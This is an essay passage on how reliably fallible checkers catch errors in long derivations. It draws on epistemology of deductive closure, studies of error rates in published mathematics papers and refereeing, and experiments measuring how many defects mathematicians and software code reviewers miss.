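Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, defends closure even for many premises. He holds that in extreme cases people know things that are objectively improbable. On his account, knowledge depends on whether the person could easily have been wrong, and a low probability of being right doesn't settle that. In a passage that Schechter quotes, Williamson says that people in the preface paradox can know the whole conjunction without knowing that they know it. A defender of closure could say the same about justification, so that a thinker who finishes a long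 deduction is justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that they are justified.

Schechter answers with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn the plane, then learns that the altitude makes hypoxia likely. Hypoxia is a lack of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the sufferer noticing. The pilot is unaffected and the calculation is correct, but it would still be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking the figures again. This seems right, and an overseer is in much the same position because they must decide whether to act on a conclusion without knowing if their own checking was good enough.

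The most direct defence of single-premise closure distinguishes two kinds of luck. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* describes Beth, an excellent logician. While Beth slept, her rival had a chip put in Beth's brain that has a 90 per cent chance of ruining any deduction she starts. Beth does not know about the chip. On her first attempt it happens to stay inactive, and she deduces q from p as competently as ever. Intuitively, she now knows q, although she was unlikely to reason well.

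Beth was lucky in the way that an employee is lucky to overhear that he will be fired. He found out by luck, but he does know. Luck rules out knowledge when the belief could easily have been false. For example, a driver in a district full of barn façades happens to look at one of the few real barns. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of a façade. Beth's belief that q could not easily have been false in this way, because she knows p and p entails q.

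Smith (2013), in *Two notions of epistemic risk*, draws a similar distinction between the risk that a person's reasoning leads to some false belief and the risk that a particular belief is false, given that the reasoning led to it. In the height example, the applicant ends up believing that they will be between 175 and 176 cm tall in 90 per cent of situations. That belief is false in a tenth of those situations, which is the same risk that the premise already carried, because the reasoning produces a different belief when it misfires.

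These replies may well save closure as a principle about knowledge, but they don't remove the overseer's doubt. Beth knows q because her deduction was in fact competent, but an overseer is still trying to find out whether every step is sound. Beth is also unaware of the chip, whereas an overseer who has measured their own miss rate knows how often they go wrong. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* argues that closure is compatible with the intuition that a mistake is likely after a long series of deductions, and does not try to dispel that intuition.

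Schechter considers another objection, which he adapts from the philosopher David Lewis, that a thinker may be unable to coherently distrust their own basic rules of inference. Similarly, it would be incoherent for a consumer magazine to rate itself as less reliable than a rival, because it would be recommending its own advice and telling readers not to follow it. Schechter doubts the objection, but his argument doesn't depend on whether it is right, because the main risk in a long deduction is that the thinker misapplies a good rule.

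He also considers the worry that his argument proves too much. If people should allow for error in every rule they use, they should also allow for error in the rule for making allowances, so they could never simply follow a rule. He answers that people have limited time and attention and should check their reasoning only as much as is reasonable. Beyond some point, more checking may introduce more errors than it corrects.

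### Does checking add more chances of error?

Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, presents this last worry as a paradox. People commonly assume that every extra step in fallible reasoning adds potential error. But checking a proof, filling its gaps and consulting an expert are all extra steps, so if the assumption were right, these precautions would make a conclusion less reliable.

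Roush answers that the assumption treats every step as another claim in a conjunction, a statement that several things are all true. A conjunction can't become more probable as it gets longer. But a person who relies on a check uses it to decide what to believe about the conclusion, rather than asserting that the original reasoning and the check were both right. Roush calls this relation "composition".

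In her main example, a mechanic says that a car needs a new battery. The driver thinks that the mechanic is right about such things 90 per cent of the time, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the driver has judged him correctly. Multiplying the two gives 72 per cent. But the car may need a battery even if the driver has misjudged the mechanic. With nothing else to go on, Roush puts that chance at 50 per cent, so the probability that the car needs a battery is

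0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

If the driver also knew that the mechanic's reliability was between 85 and 95 per cent even when misjudged, the answer would be between 89 and 91 per cent.

The same reasoning shows how a fallible check can raise confidence in a derivation. Suppose that 70 of 100 derivations are sound. A checker passes 90 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones:

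| | Passes | Draws an objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Unsound | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Out of every 100 derivations, 75 pass the check and 63 of those are sound, so a pass raises confidence in a derivation from 70 to 84 per cent. The chance that a derivation is both sound and judged correctly is 63 per cent, but that is a share of all derivations, so it doesn't measure the reliability of one that has passed. An objection lowers confidence to 28 per cent. Weighted by how often each verdict occurs, the two confidence levels average 70 per cent, so before the verdict is known, a check can't be expected to raise confidence on average. It is still useful because it helps to separate sound derivations from unsound ones.

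A pass raises confidence only if the checker passes sound derivations more often than unsound ones. If the checker passed 90 per cent of both kinds, a pass would leave confidence at 70 per cent. Reading a derivation again helps only if the second reading can catch what the first one missed. If the checker repeats the same oversights, confidence stays at 84 per cent, but a second pass whose errors are independent of the first's would raise it to about 92. Roush suggests that this is why people check inferences in reverse order or ask somebody else to look.

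Filling gaps can also help because it replaces a large inference with several smaller ones, so their risks replace the old risk instead of adding to it. The change is an improvement only if the smaller inferences together are less risky than the large one. Roush notes that they may be riskier for a talented reasoner who finds small steps tedious and stops concentrating.

Roush also applies composition to the derivation itself, where it helps less. A derivation is still sound only if all its premises are true and every step is valid. Composition affects only the probability that the conclusion is true.

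Roush considers an argument that moves from a premise, A, to B, then C, then D. The premise is 95 per cent probable, and so is each later line if the line before it is true. If C is 50 per cent likely to be true even when B is false, the probability of C is about 88 per cent. To be as probable as C, D would need about a 64 per cent chance of being true when C is false (Roush rounds and gets 57). Her calculation suggests that a long argument stays reliable only if each line is, on average, at least halfway plausible without the line before it. An overseer who finds the intermediate lines as surprising as the conclusion can't assume they are that plausible.

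## How often do faulty proofs pass mathematical refereeing?

Mathematics journals normally ask another specialist, called a referee, to check a paper's proofs before accepting it, so a faulty proof in print has usually got past at least one expert. The share of published papers with faulty proofs corresponds to the residual error rate r, but for whole papers instead of single steps. Hardly anyone has tried to measure that share, and the best-known estimate, one paper in three, is based on the work of a single careful reader.

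### George Bergman's 84 reviews

George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reports on papers that journals have already published. He read the papers closely, which few of its reviewers do, and he found errors in many of them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, counted the reviews that reported errors, first in an early batch of 51 and later in the full set:

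| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a serious error | 17 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| Papers with an incorrect result | 8 (16%) | 11 (13%) |

Lamport counted a paper if a proof or a result in it contained an incorrect statement that the author believed to be correct. He left out misprints and easily fixed mistakes. In 17 of the 28 papers, Bergman found a serious error but did not report that a result was false.

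For about ten years, Lamport told audiences that there was evidence of incorrect theorems in a third of refereed mathematics papers. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) withdrew the claim and apologised, because that figure included incorrect proofs as well as incorrect theorems. By his count, the figure for incorrect results alone is 13 per cent.

Two of the eight incorrect results in the first batch were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. Apart from the false premise, the reasoning in these two papers may have been correct, so a checker who accepted their premises and examined only the steps might have been right to pass them. Without these two papers, the share with a fault of their own falls to 15 in 51, or 29 per cent.

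Bergman's papers were not a random sample, since they all came from his own area. He specialises in ring theory, a branch of algebra. Even a random sample of 84 papers would only narrow the error rate to between about 24 and 44 per cent. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should differ much. Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, replies that reasons are easy to imagine. For example, authors in one area may be unusually careless, or the way papers reached Bergman may have favoured bad ones. Bernstein also points out that Lamport doesn't list the errors, so checking the count means going through the reviews again.

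The count also depends on Lamport's judgement of what each author believed. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and was somewhat reassured to get 17 both times. But the second time he found one review borderline and counted it as no error to match the earlier total. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although the second count would otherwise have been only 18.

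Bergman could also make mistakes. If he noticed a serious error in only 80 per cent of the papers that had one, the true share of such papers would be 42 per cent instead of 33. Any mistaken objections would lower that share.

### Why published corrections undercount errors

Bernstein cites Joseph Grcar's 2013 paper *Errors and corrections in mathematics literature*, which found that in almost every area of mathematics, well under 1 per cent of papers had received an erratum (a published correction). If a third of papers contain serious errors, journals have corrected fewer than one in thirty of those papers.

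Grcar thought that mathematicians probably make mistakes as often as other researchers do. He noticed that mathematics journals give correction procedures much less prominence in their editorial guidelines than journals in other sciences do. He suggested that a culture of perfection discourages mathematicians from discussing mistakes. Bernstein finds this argument weak. Logic alone can in principle settle whether a complete proof is correct, so there is reason to expect fewer errors in mathematics, and Grcar had only a few examples of mathematicians suppressing errors.

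Errata would undercount errors even if every author were eager to publish them, because somebody first has to find the fault. That can take decades. Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, keeps a list of cases:

- Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem about abelian categories, a kind of algebraic structure, in 1961. Many people knew and used it before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002.
- I. N. Baker published an argument about complex functions in 1970, and later authors reused it. In 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith described a flaw that Julien Duval had recently noticed, and showed that nobody could repair it because the claim was false.
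- Semyon Alesker published a theorem in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, in 1999. He retracted it in 2007 and wrote that he did not know whether it was true.

A count of errata made today leaves out the faults in recent papers that will take just as long to surface.

A second expert reading can also miss errors in a proof. In 2007 a refereed paper offered a proof that anyone who could break XCB, a method of encrypting disks, could also break AES, a widely used cipher that nobody knows how to break quickly. XCB became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper reported an exploitable flaw in the proof and offered a new security theorem for disk blocks of normal length. In October 2024 two groups independently published fast attacks that work at those lengths too, and one group traced the problem to a flaw in both proofs. The researchers who caught the first flaw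 had missed this one, as had their referees.

Such cases show that serious faults get through refereeing, but we can't calculate a rate from them because a list of faulty papers leaves out the sound ones.

### Automated scans of thousands of papers

AI systems can read far more papers than Bergman could. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used one to examine papers from arXiv, the online repository where mathematicians post their work, often before a journal has refereed it. The system compared each paper's argument with a proof that the AI model produced itself. The rate at which it reported errors varied by field:

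| Field | Papers | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

Rivin does not report how many of these errors a mathematician confirmed, and there are good reasons to doubt the verdicts. The system flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. For four, it concluded that both Euler and the model were wrong, and for a fifth that Euler's paper was merely incomplete. One supposed counterexample to Euler uses a series with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. The published explanation describes the gaps between these exponents as unbounded, but they are never larger than 2.

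The model also made errors about as often as it flagged papers. In category theory, it got 8.5 per cent of theorems wrong and flagged 6.1 per cent of papers, so false alarms alone could account for every flagged paper.

Rivin's totals are inconsistent as well. He counts over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the rows of his table add up to about 49,000. Elsewhere he gives category theory an error rate of zero, which the summary he posted with the paper bases on just 93 papers. That summary also gives the rate for geometric topology as 6.5 per cent of 13,209 papers instead of 3.6 per cent of 446. The scan shows that a machine can produce referee reports in bulk, but its error rates are not reliable enough to compare with Lamport's.

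The share of papers found to contain errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 published AI papers, and the model flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of them. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. Only between 24 and 36 per cent of the papers, depending on where they had appeared, had a potentially substantive mistake. This range includes Lamport's one in three, but it is not independent support for his figure, because the papers come from another subject and a model, not a mathematician, judged how serious the mistakes were.

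### A way to measure the rate properly

Bernstein argues that the existing evidence can't rule out either that fewer than 1 per cent of papers with proofs contain an error or that more than 50 per cent do. He proposes drawing about 100 papers at random and establishing beyond dispute whether the proofs in each are correct. If they are, he would write a version in which a computer can check every step. If a proof is wrong, he would publish a counterexample to one of its steps. Neither outcome depends on how often a human reader misses errors, whereas a very careful rereading might repeat the author's oversight.

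A random sample of this size can rule out a very low error rate, a very high one, or both. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding errors in 28 or more of 84 papers would be about one in 10³⁴. If all 100 papers were correct, a rate above 50 per cent would be ruled out, but a rate of up to about 3 per cent would remain possible. Bernstein can leave a few papers unresolved without affecting the conclusion much, unless the true rate is close to zero.

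Bernstein limited his own attempt to papers that analyse algorithms for attacking cryptographic systems and were posted to a cryptography preprint server in 2024. People rely on these analyses when choosing which systems are safe. The result will not be directly comparable with Lamport's count, because the pool includes papers that no referee has seen and because Bernstein counts any false claim in a proof as an error, even one that is very easy to fix. He defends this rule by arguing that a theorem should be trustworthy as stated. His rule is also closer to the definition of a faulty step, which does not depend on how hard the step is to repair.

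### From a rate per paper to a rate per step

Suppose that a share q of published papers contain at least one faulty step, and that each paper has n steps with the same independent chance r of being faulty. The share of papers without a fault is then (1 − r)ⁿ, so

r = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

If one paper in three is flawed and a paper has 200 steps, r is about 0.2 per cent. The 200 is an assumption, because nobody has counted the steps in a typical paper and there is no agreed way to divide a proof into steps. The next table shows how r changes with the assumed length and with the share of flawed papers, which ranges from Bernstein's low possibility to his high one.

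| Steps per paper | 1% of papers flawed | 10% flawed | 33% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.81% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

The highest rate per step, r, in the table is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Even if we accept Lamport's figure of one in three, r varies by a factor of 20 depending on the assumed proof length.

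A derivation as long as five papers, written and checked to the same standard, would be sound with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, whether a paper has 50 steps or 1,000. An overseer can therefore calculate this probability from the derivation's length in journal papers, without estimating r.

The conversion also assumes that faults are spread evenly among authors. If careless authors write half of the papers and perfect ones write the other half, two thirds of the careless authors' papers have to be flawed to give one in three overall. Many of those papers would contain more than one fault, so with 200 steps to a paper, the average r would be 0.27 per cent instead of 0.20.

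Lamport's count may overstate the risk to a single conclusion, because he counted a paper if any of its proofs contained a serious error, and papers often prove several results. The main theorem may not have depended on the faulty proof.

### How referees read

If a paper has 200 steps, Lamport's figure gives the same r as the running example, where e was 1 per cent and m was 20 per cent. But many other pairs of e and m with the same product fit equally well. For example, r would be the same if an author had an e of 0.25 per cent and the referee missed 80 per cent of faults. Evidence about how referees work helps narrow down the values of e and m.

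Greiffenhagen's interviewees said refereeing a paper takes them roughly eight to ten hours on average. That is about two and a half to three minutes for each step of a 200-step paper, including time to fill in gaps. But one said 50 hours was not unusual, and another recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks. Editors usually ask for only one report on correctness because checking is so laborious. The main exception is important results at leading journals.

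Referees usually begin by working out the structure of the argument to find the places where they expect trouble. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from his own attempts at the problem that the crucial move had to be there. Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. But one referee of a 34-page paper read the first part very carefully, found it excellent, and then "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

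Referees also tend to check less when an author has a long record of papers that have held up, and more when the author is a recent PhD or an established mathematician working outside their usual area. This saves time and does little harm if the trusted authors are more careful. But referees probably miss the largest share of errors in papers by the authors they trust most.

Greiffenhagen found that some referee reports were sketchy or had comments on only the first half of a paper. An editor who has already kept the author waiting for months may accept such a report. One editor said that in such cases he usually published the paper "grudgingly".

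Greiffenhagen summarises earlier surveys that had similar findings. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove asked 13 editors in 2010, and only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. About half thought that referees did this well. In 2014, Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians, who disagreed about whether a referee should check every detail or could trust certain authors. Andersen's seven interviewees typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious.

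Selective reading limits how low a referee's miss rate can go. Suppose the passages a referee studies contain 60 per cent of a paper's faults, and the referee catches 80 per cent of those and none of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52 per cent. A referee who caught every fault in those passages would still miss 40 per cent of the total, and could do better only by reading more of the paper or choosing the passages better.

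### Experiments with mathematicians

Experimenters can measure errors in checking more directly by giving people arguments whose faults are already known. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber asked eight research mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, to think aloud while they judged up to eight short arguments in that field. He presented four as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, and the other four, which were harder, as submissions to an expository journal. Five participants had time for only two of the harder arguments.

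Three arguments contained clear faults, four were sound, and one was open to dispute. The participants' verdicts were as follows:

| Arguments | Readings | Accepted | Rejected | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three faulty | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Four sound | 21 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| One disputed | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Nobody missed a clear fault in the 24 readings. If the readings were independent, this would suggest a miss rate of at most about 12 per cent, but they covered only three arguments, and the faults were not subtle. One proof, presented as a student's, assumed the conclusion in its second line. The third faulty argument, which Weber wrote himself, relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3.

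The disputed argument goes directly from n × n = 3x, where x is an integer, to the conclusion that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians saw that a standard theorem justifies this step: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. They disagreed about whether a student on an introductory course could use that theorem without proving or even mentioning it. Because the dispute was about which premises the student could assume, it is little evidence of how well the participants could judge an inference. An overseer can avoid this kind of dispute by settling in advance which results the derivation may use.

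#### How they decided about individual steps

Weber also recorded 225 times when a participant read a statement whose validity they could judge. Participants accepted 199 of these statements, 122 at once without explicit comment and 77 after some thought. They constructed what Weber counted as a proof for only 15 of the 77. They rejected 20 statements and could not decide about the other 6.

The participants relied on an informal argument in 33 other cases and on examples in 19. One participant considered the claim that every natural number is a power of 2 multiplied by an odd number. He tried a few numbers up to 6, which he wrongly described as "2 cubed times 3", and decided that the claim sounded reasonable. The claim is true, so his mistake did not lead him to a wrong conclusion.

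Testing examples is a good way to catch a false step if a small number refutes it. Anyone who tested Weber's planted claim on 5, 9 and 13 would have found the fault at 9. But the method can fail when exceptions are rare. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but gives 41 × 41 when n is 40. A reader who tested the first dozen values would probably accept the false claim that it always gives primes.

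Weber's participants had at most about twenty minutes per proof, and some might have been more rigorous with more time. Several also said they would check differently in their own fields. One relied on intuition in his own subject and checked every step in unfamiliar ones, while another was inclined to simply believe a published proof in a field he didn't know.

People don't always describe their own checking accurately. Several participants told Weber that they read through a proof for the general picture before examining the details, but *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, by Inglis and Alcock, reports that Weber found no example of this in his recordings of them at work. What referees tell interviewers may also be inaccurate.

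Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements while mathematicians and first-year undergraduates read proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features of the arguments. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were looking for the unstated reason why one line followed from another. This habit would help a reader find a gap. It would help less with a fault like the cancellation in the 2 = 1 puzzle, whose cause lay several lines back.

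Expertise makes a large difference. Weber describes an earlier experiment in which he and Alcock gave a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory underlying calculus, to 13 undergraduate mathematics students. Only six rejected it, a miss rate of 54 per cent. Only two of those six had a legitimate mathematical reason, so the miss rate rises to 85 per cent if the other four are also counted as misses. An overseer who can follow each step of a derivation but has little experience of the subject may perform more like these students than like Weber's professors.

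#### When mathematicians disagree

A larger experiment found much less agreement. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one supposed proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The participants disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it.

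We cannot calculate a miss rate from this result, because accepting the argument was a miss only if the argument was faulty. If it was sound, the participants who rejected it raised a false alarm. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. If they are right, some participants may have been answering different questions.

In the experiment, most participants who had accepted the argument did not change their minds when the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. That would be reasonable if the objection was bad or depended on a stricter standard. But it also means that a person who has passed a faulty step may stand by it even after someone points out the problem. The rate at which faults survive checking therefore depends both on how often people overlook them and on how often people dismiss correct objections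 to them.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that disagreement depends on the kind of argument. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid.

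This consensus is mainly evidence that f, the false-alarm rate, is low for ordinary sound proofs, since nearly everyone accepts them. But readers who accepted every proof would also agree about the sound ones. To measure m, the miss rate, an experimenter has to include ordinary-looking proofs with faults and count how many readers notice.

None of these experiments reproduces a referee's job. The participants judged short arguments and knew that the experimenter wanted a verdict on each, whereas a referee has to stay alert through dozens of pages that are probably mostly correct. The mathematicians who wrote those pages will also have removed the faults they could see, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder to notice than those in Weber's examples.

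### Estimating the miss rate from the faults that referees find

Another way to estimate m is to compare the faults that referees catch with those that they let through:

m = faults missed / (faults missed + faults caught)

If 13 per cent of published papers contain an incorrect result, as Lamport's count suggests, the formula used earlier implies roughly 0.14 such errors per paper. There is no comparable count of the errors referees catch, but Greiffenhagen reports that they very rarely discover a mistake serious enough to destroy a proof. One interviewee had not encountered many such mistakes in their career.

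If referees catch a fatal mistake in one paper out of 20, m is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.05), or about 74 per cent. If they catch one in every five papers, which seems hard to reconcile with the interviews, m is about 41 per cent. Both figures are well above the 20 per cent in the running example. They could still be too high, because many of Greiffenhagen's editors worked for leading journals, whose papers may contain fewer errors than the ones Bergman reviewed. They could also be too high because referees often ask authors to fill gaps, and some of those gaps may have concealed fatal mistakes that nobody recorded as fatal.

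Journals could replace this guesswork with a count, since they hold the referees' objections and the authors' replies. Greiffenhagen collected about 100 reports on correctness from the people he interviewed, but he could not get access to any journal's archive.

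## How many defects do software code reviewers miss?

Experimenters can measure the miss rate, m, directly by giving reviewers a program with known defects and counting how many they miss. Refereeing records don't allow this because nobody knows how many faults a submitted paper contained. Software researchers have also varied the instructions, the reviewers and the kinds of defect, so their results give some idea of what raises or lowers m.

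Programmers check each other's work in two main ways. In a formal inspection, which Michael Fagan described in 1976, inspectors study a document or program separately and then meet to record the defects. Most organisations now use a lighter process, in which an author uses an online tool to submit a change to the program and colleagues comment on it when they have time. The author revises the change until the reviewers approve it or the author gives up.

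### Where the figure of 57 per cent comes from

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) report in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* that inspections find on average only 57 per cent of the defects in code and design documents, which would mean that they miss 43 per cent. The figure comes from a literature review that both of them had worked on. An early version of that review is a technical report by Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*.

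Briand and colleagues did their review to simulate how much money inspections save, not to estimate an average. For the simulation, they needed a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for the share of defects that inspectors find. They chose 19, 57 and 70 per cent for code, and 25, 57 and 84 per cent for design documents. The 57 per cent for code is an average of five sources, including a project of about 700,000 lines, where inspectors found 64 per cent of the defects in the code, and an experiment in which 59 experienced professionals found 38 per cent on average. The 57 per cent for design documents is the midpoint of only two figures.

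A single reviewer probably misses more than 43 per cent of defects. One reason is that companies don't know how many defects a program contained, and may count only those found by the end of testing. Suppose an inspection finds 57 defects and later testing finds another 43. The company will record that the inspectors found 57 per cent. If 14 more defects are never found, the inspectors really found 57 out of 114, or half.

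Briand and colleagues also acknowledge that companies with poor results may be less likely to collect or publish them. And an inspection is usually a team effort. In one project they reviewed, three to five people took part in each inspection, so the team's miss rate would be lower than a typical member's.

### Experiments with students

To measure how many defects reviewers miss, experimenters use material whose defects they already know. *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading* describes a 2001 experiment at Osaka University. Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues planted 15 defects in the design documents for a software system and gave the documents to 59 third-year students. The documents were diagrams, not code, and ran to 18 or 24 pages.

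The students had up to two hours. Twenty-one used a checklist of 20 questions and found 70 per cent of the defects on average, which implies an m of 30 per cent. The other 38 each read from the perspective of a user, a designer or an implementer and found 69 per cent. The checklist result is easier to interpret because those students examined all the diagrams, while the others saw only the ones relevant to their role. In a training session the week before, the students had drawn some of the same kinds of diagram for the same system, which may have helped them find the defects.

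Students did much worse with short programs. *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (Runeson, Stefik and Andrews, 2014) compares three experiments in which a total of 66 students read programs of about 190 to 250 lines, each with nine known faults. On average, the students found 2.4 faults in the first experiment, 2.9 in the second and 2.5 in the third, so they missed 73, 67 and 73 per cent.

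In the first two experiments, a programmer had made the faults naturally while writing the programs, but in the third the experimenters planted them. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate of m too low. The similar results show no sign of this, but the programs, students and reading methods also differed.

The students also made roughly as many false reports as correct ones. Many of the false ones were vague guesses, and the students had nothing to lose by guessing. Two or three false reports in about 200 lines would give a false-alarm rate, f, of very roughly 1 per cent per line. A checker with that rate would report an error in most sound derivations of 100 steps.

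### Visible and less visible defects

Professional developers miss some defects far more often than others. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues compared two defects with the same cause. They recruited 146 people online, most of whom worked in software, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Both versions of the code used outside input without checking it, which left the program vulnerable to attack.

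For 80 participants, the program inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command, so an attacker could type text that changed the command, a well-known attack called SQL injection. For the other 66, the program let employees buy a negative number of holiday days and credited them with money instead of charging them.

At the first reading, 35 per cent of the participants missed the SQL injection and 79 per cent missed the negative number. The chance of detection was therefore about three times as high for the SQL injection, at 65 per cent compared with 21. Braz and colleagues say that developers are seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection, but their figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the number of people who found a defect divided by the number who missed it.

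Participants who noticed the SQL injection often said it was a common problem and easy to spot. The negative-number defect has no such familiar pattern, so a reader has to ask what values the number could take and work out what the program would do with each kind. The cancellation in the 2 = 1 puzzle requires similar thought, because the line looks fine until the reader asks whether a − b could be zero.

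Real reviews show a similar pattern. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could recognise from a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated amount of memory, than defects that required them to understand more of the program, such as errors in how long it keeps a resource available.

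Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect in a change that affected more folders. This suggests that errors in long derivations may be hard to catch too, because a step may depend on a condition stated hundreds of lines earlier.

These reviews don't give a reliable estimate of m. The 374 missed defects make up 42 per cent of the total, but Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed defects in different ways. They found the caught defects by searching reviewers' comments for security-related words, and the missed ones by going through security bugs that the project later fixed. Either search could have been more complete than the other, and neither includes defects that nobody has noticed.

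### Telling reviewers what to look for

After the first reading of the holiday program, Braz and colleagues warned the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Those who had missed it could look again:

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Missed at the first reading | 28 (35%) | 52 (79%) |
| Still missed after the warning | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

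The warning nearly halved the miss rate for the SQL injection but made much less difference for the negative number. Many participants who found a defect only after the warning said they had been reading for other things, such as good programming style. Others lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem, or mistook a different error for the vulnerability.

In a later experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering website users. Some participants received an instruction before they started. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write a user's personal details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

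One group received no special instructions, and another read that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two more groups received the security instruction along with a checklist, which either had 22 general security questions or seven questions tailored to this code:

| Instructions | Participants | Missed the error log | Missed MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 32 (97%) | 26 (79%) |
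| Focus on security | 41 | 22 (54%) | 16 (39%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 19 (54%) | 15 (43%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 22 (54%) | 13 (32%) |

The paper prints 39 per cent for the last figure, but its own counts give 32.

Across both vulnerabilities, participants without instructions missed 88 per cent, and those with only the security instruction missed 46 per cent. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is also a ratio of odds. The detection rate was 54 per cent across the three groups that received the instruction, about four and a half times the 12 per cent in the group without it.

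Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, even though both had questions that pointed towards the two vulnerabilities. But with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect an improvement of ten percentage points.

Looking for one kind of defect doesn't necessarily help a reviewer find others. The holiday program also contained an ordinary programming error, which 48 per cent of participants missed on the first reading. When they looked at the code again for a vulnerability, none of those who had missed the error reported it, but the researchers had not asked them to look for it.

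These results suggest that "please check this derivation" may be a poor instruction for an overseer to give. Asking the checker to look for particular kinds of fault, such as division by something that could be zero, might work better. The overseer would then need a separate reading or question for each kind of fault that matters.

### Time, interruptions and experience

In the website experiment, participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the problem with the error log, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither factor was clearly linked to whether they noticed MD5. The researchers did not control review time or interruptions, so these links may have other explanations. For example, people who found the task interesting may have both spent longer on it and read more carefully.

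The experiments did not measure fatigue. Reviews of about 150 lines can't show whether a checker's miss rate rises over a very long derivation, or by how much, although a rise would be reasonable to expect.

The results on experience are mixed. Years of professional programming did not significantly predict who found either vulnerability in the website code. In Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security defect, possibly because the most experienced reviewers read the most difficult changes. But in the holiday experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, as were those who considered security when writing their own code. When Braz and colleagues tried out the website task on two security engineers, each found both vulnerabilities. Two people are too few to establish a miss rate, but relevant knowledge and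 regular practice may matter more than years of experience.

In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate or effective. If each developer had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing each vulnerability, as in the running example, about one developer in five would have found them all, and the chance that none of the 30 did would be less than one in 1,000. So either the developers missed more than 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities, or at least one vulnerability was much harder to find than the others.

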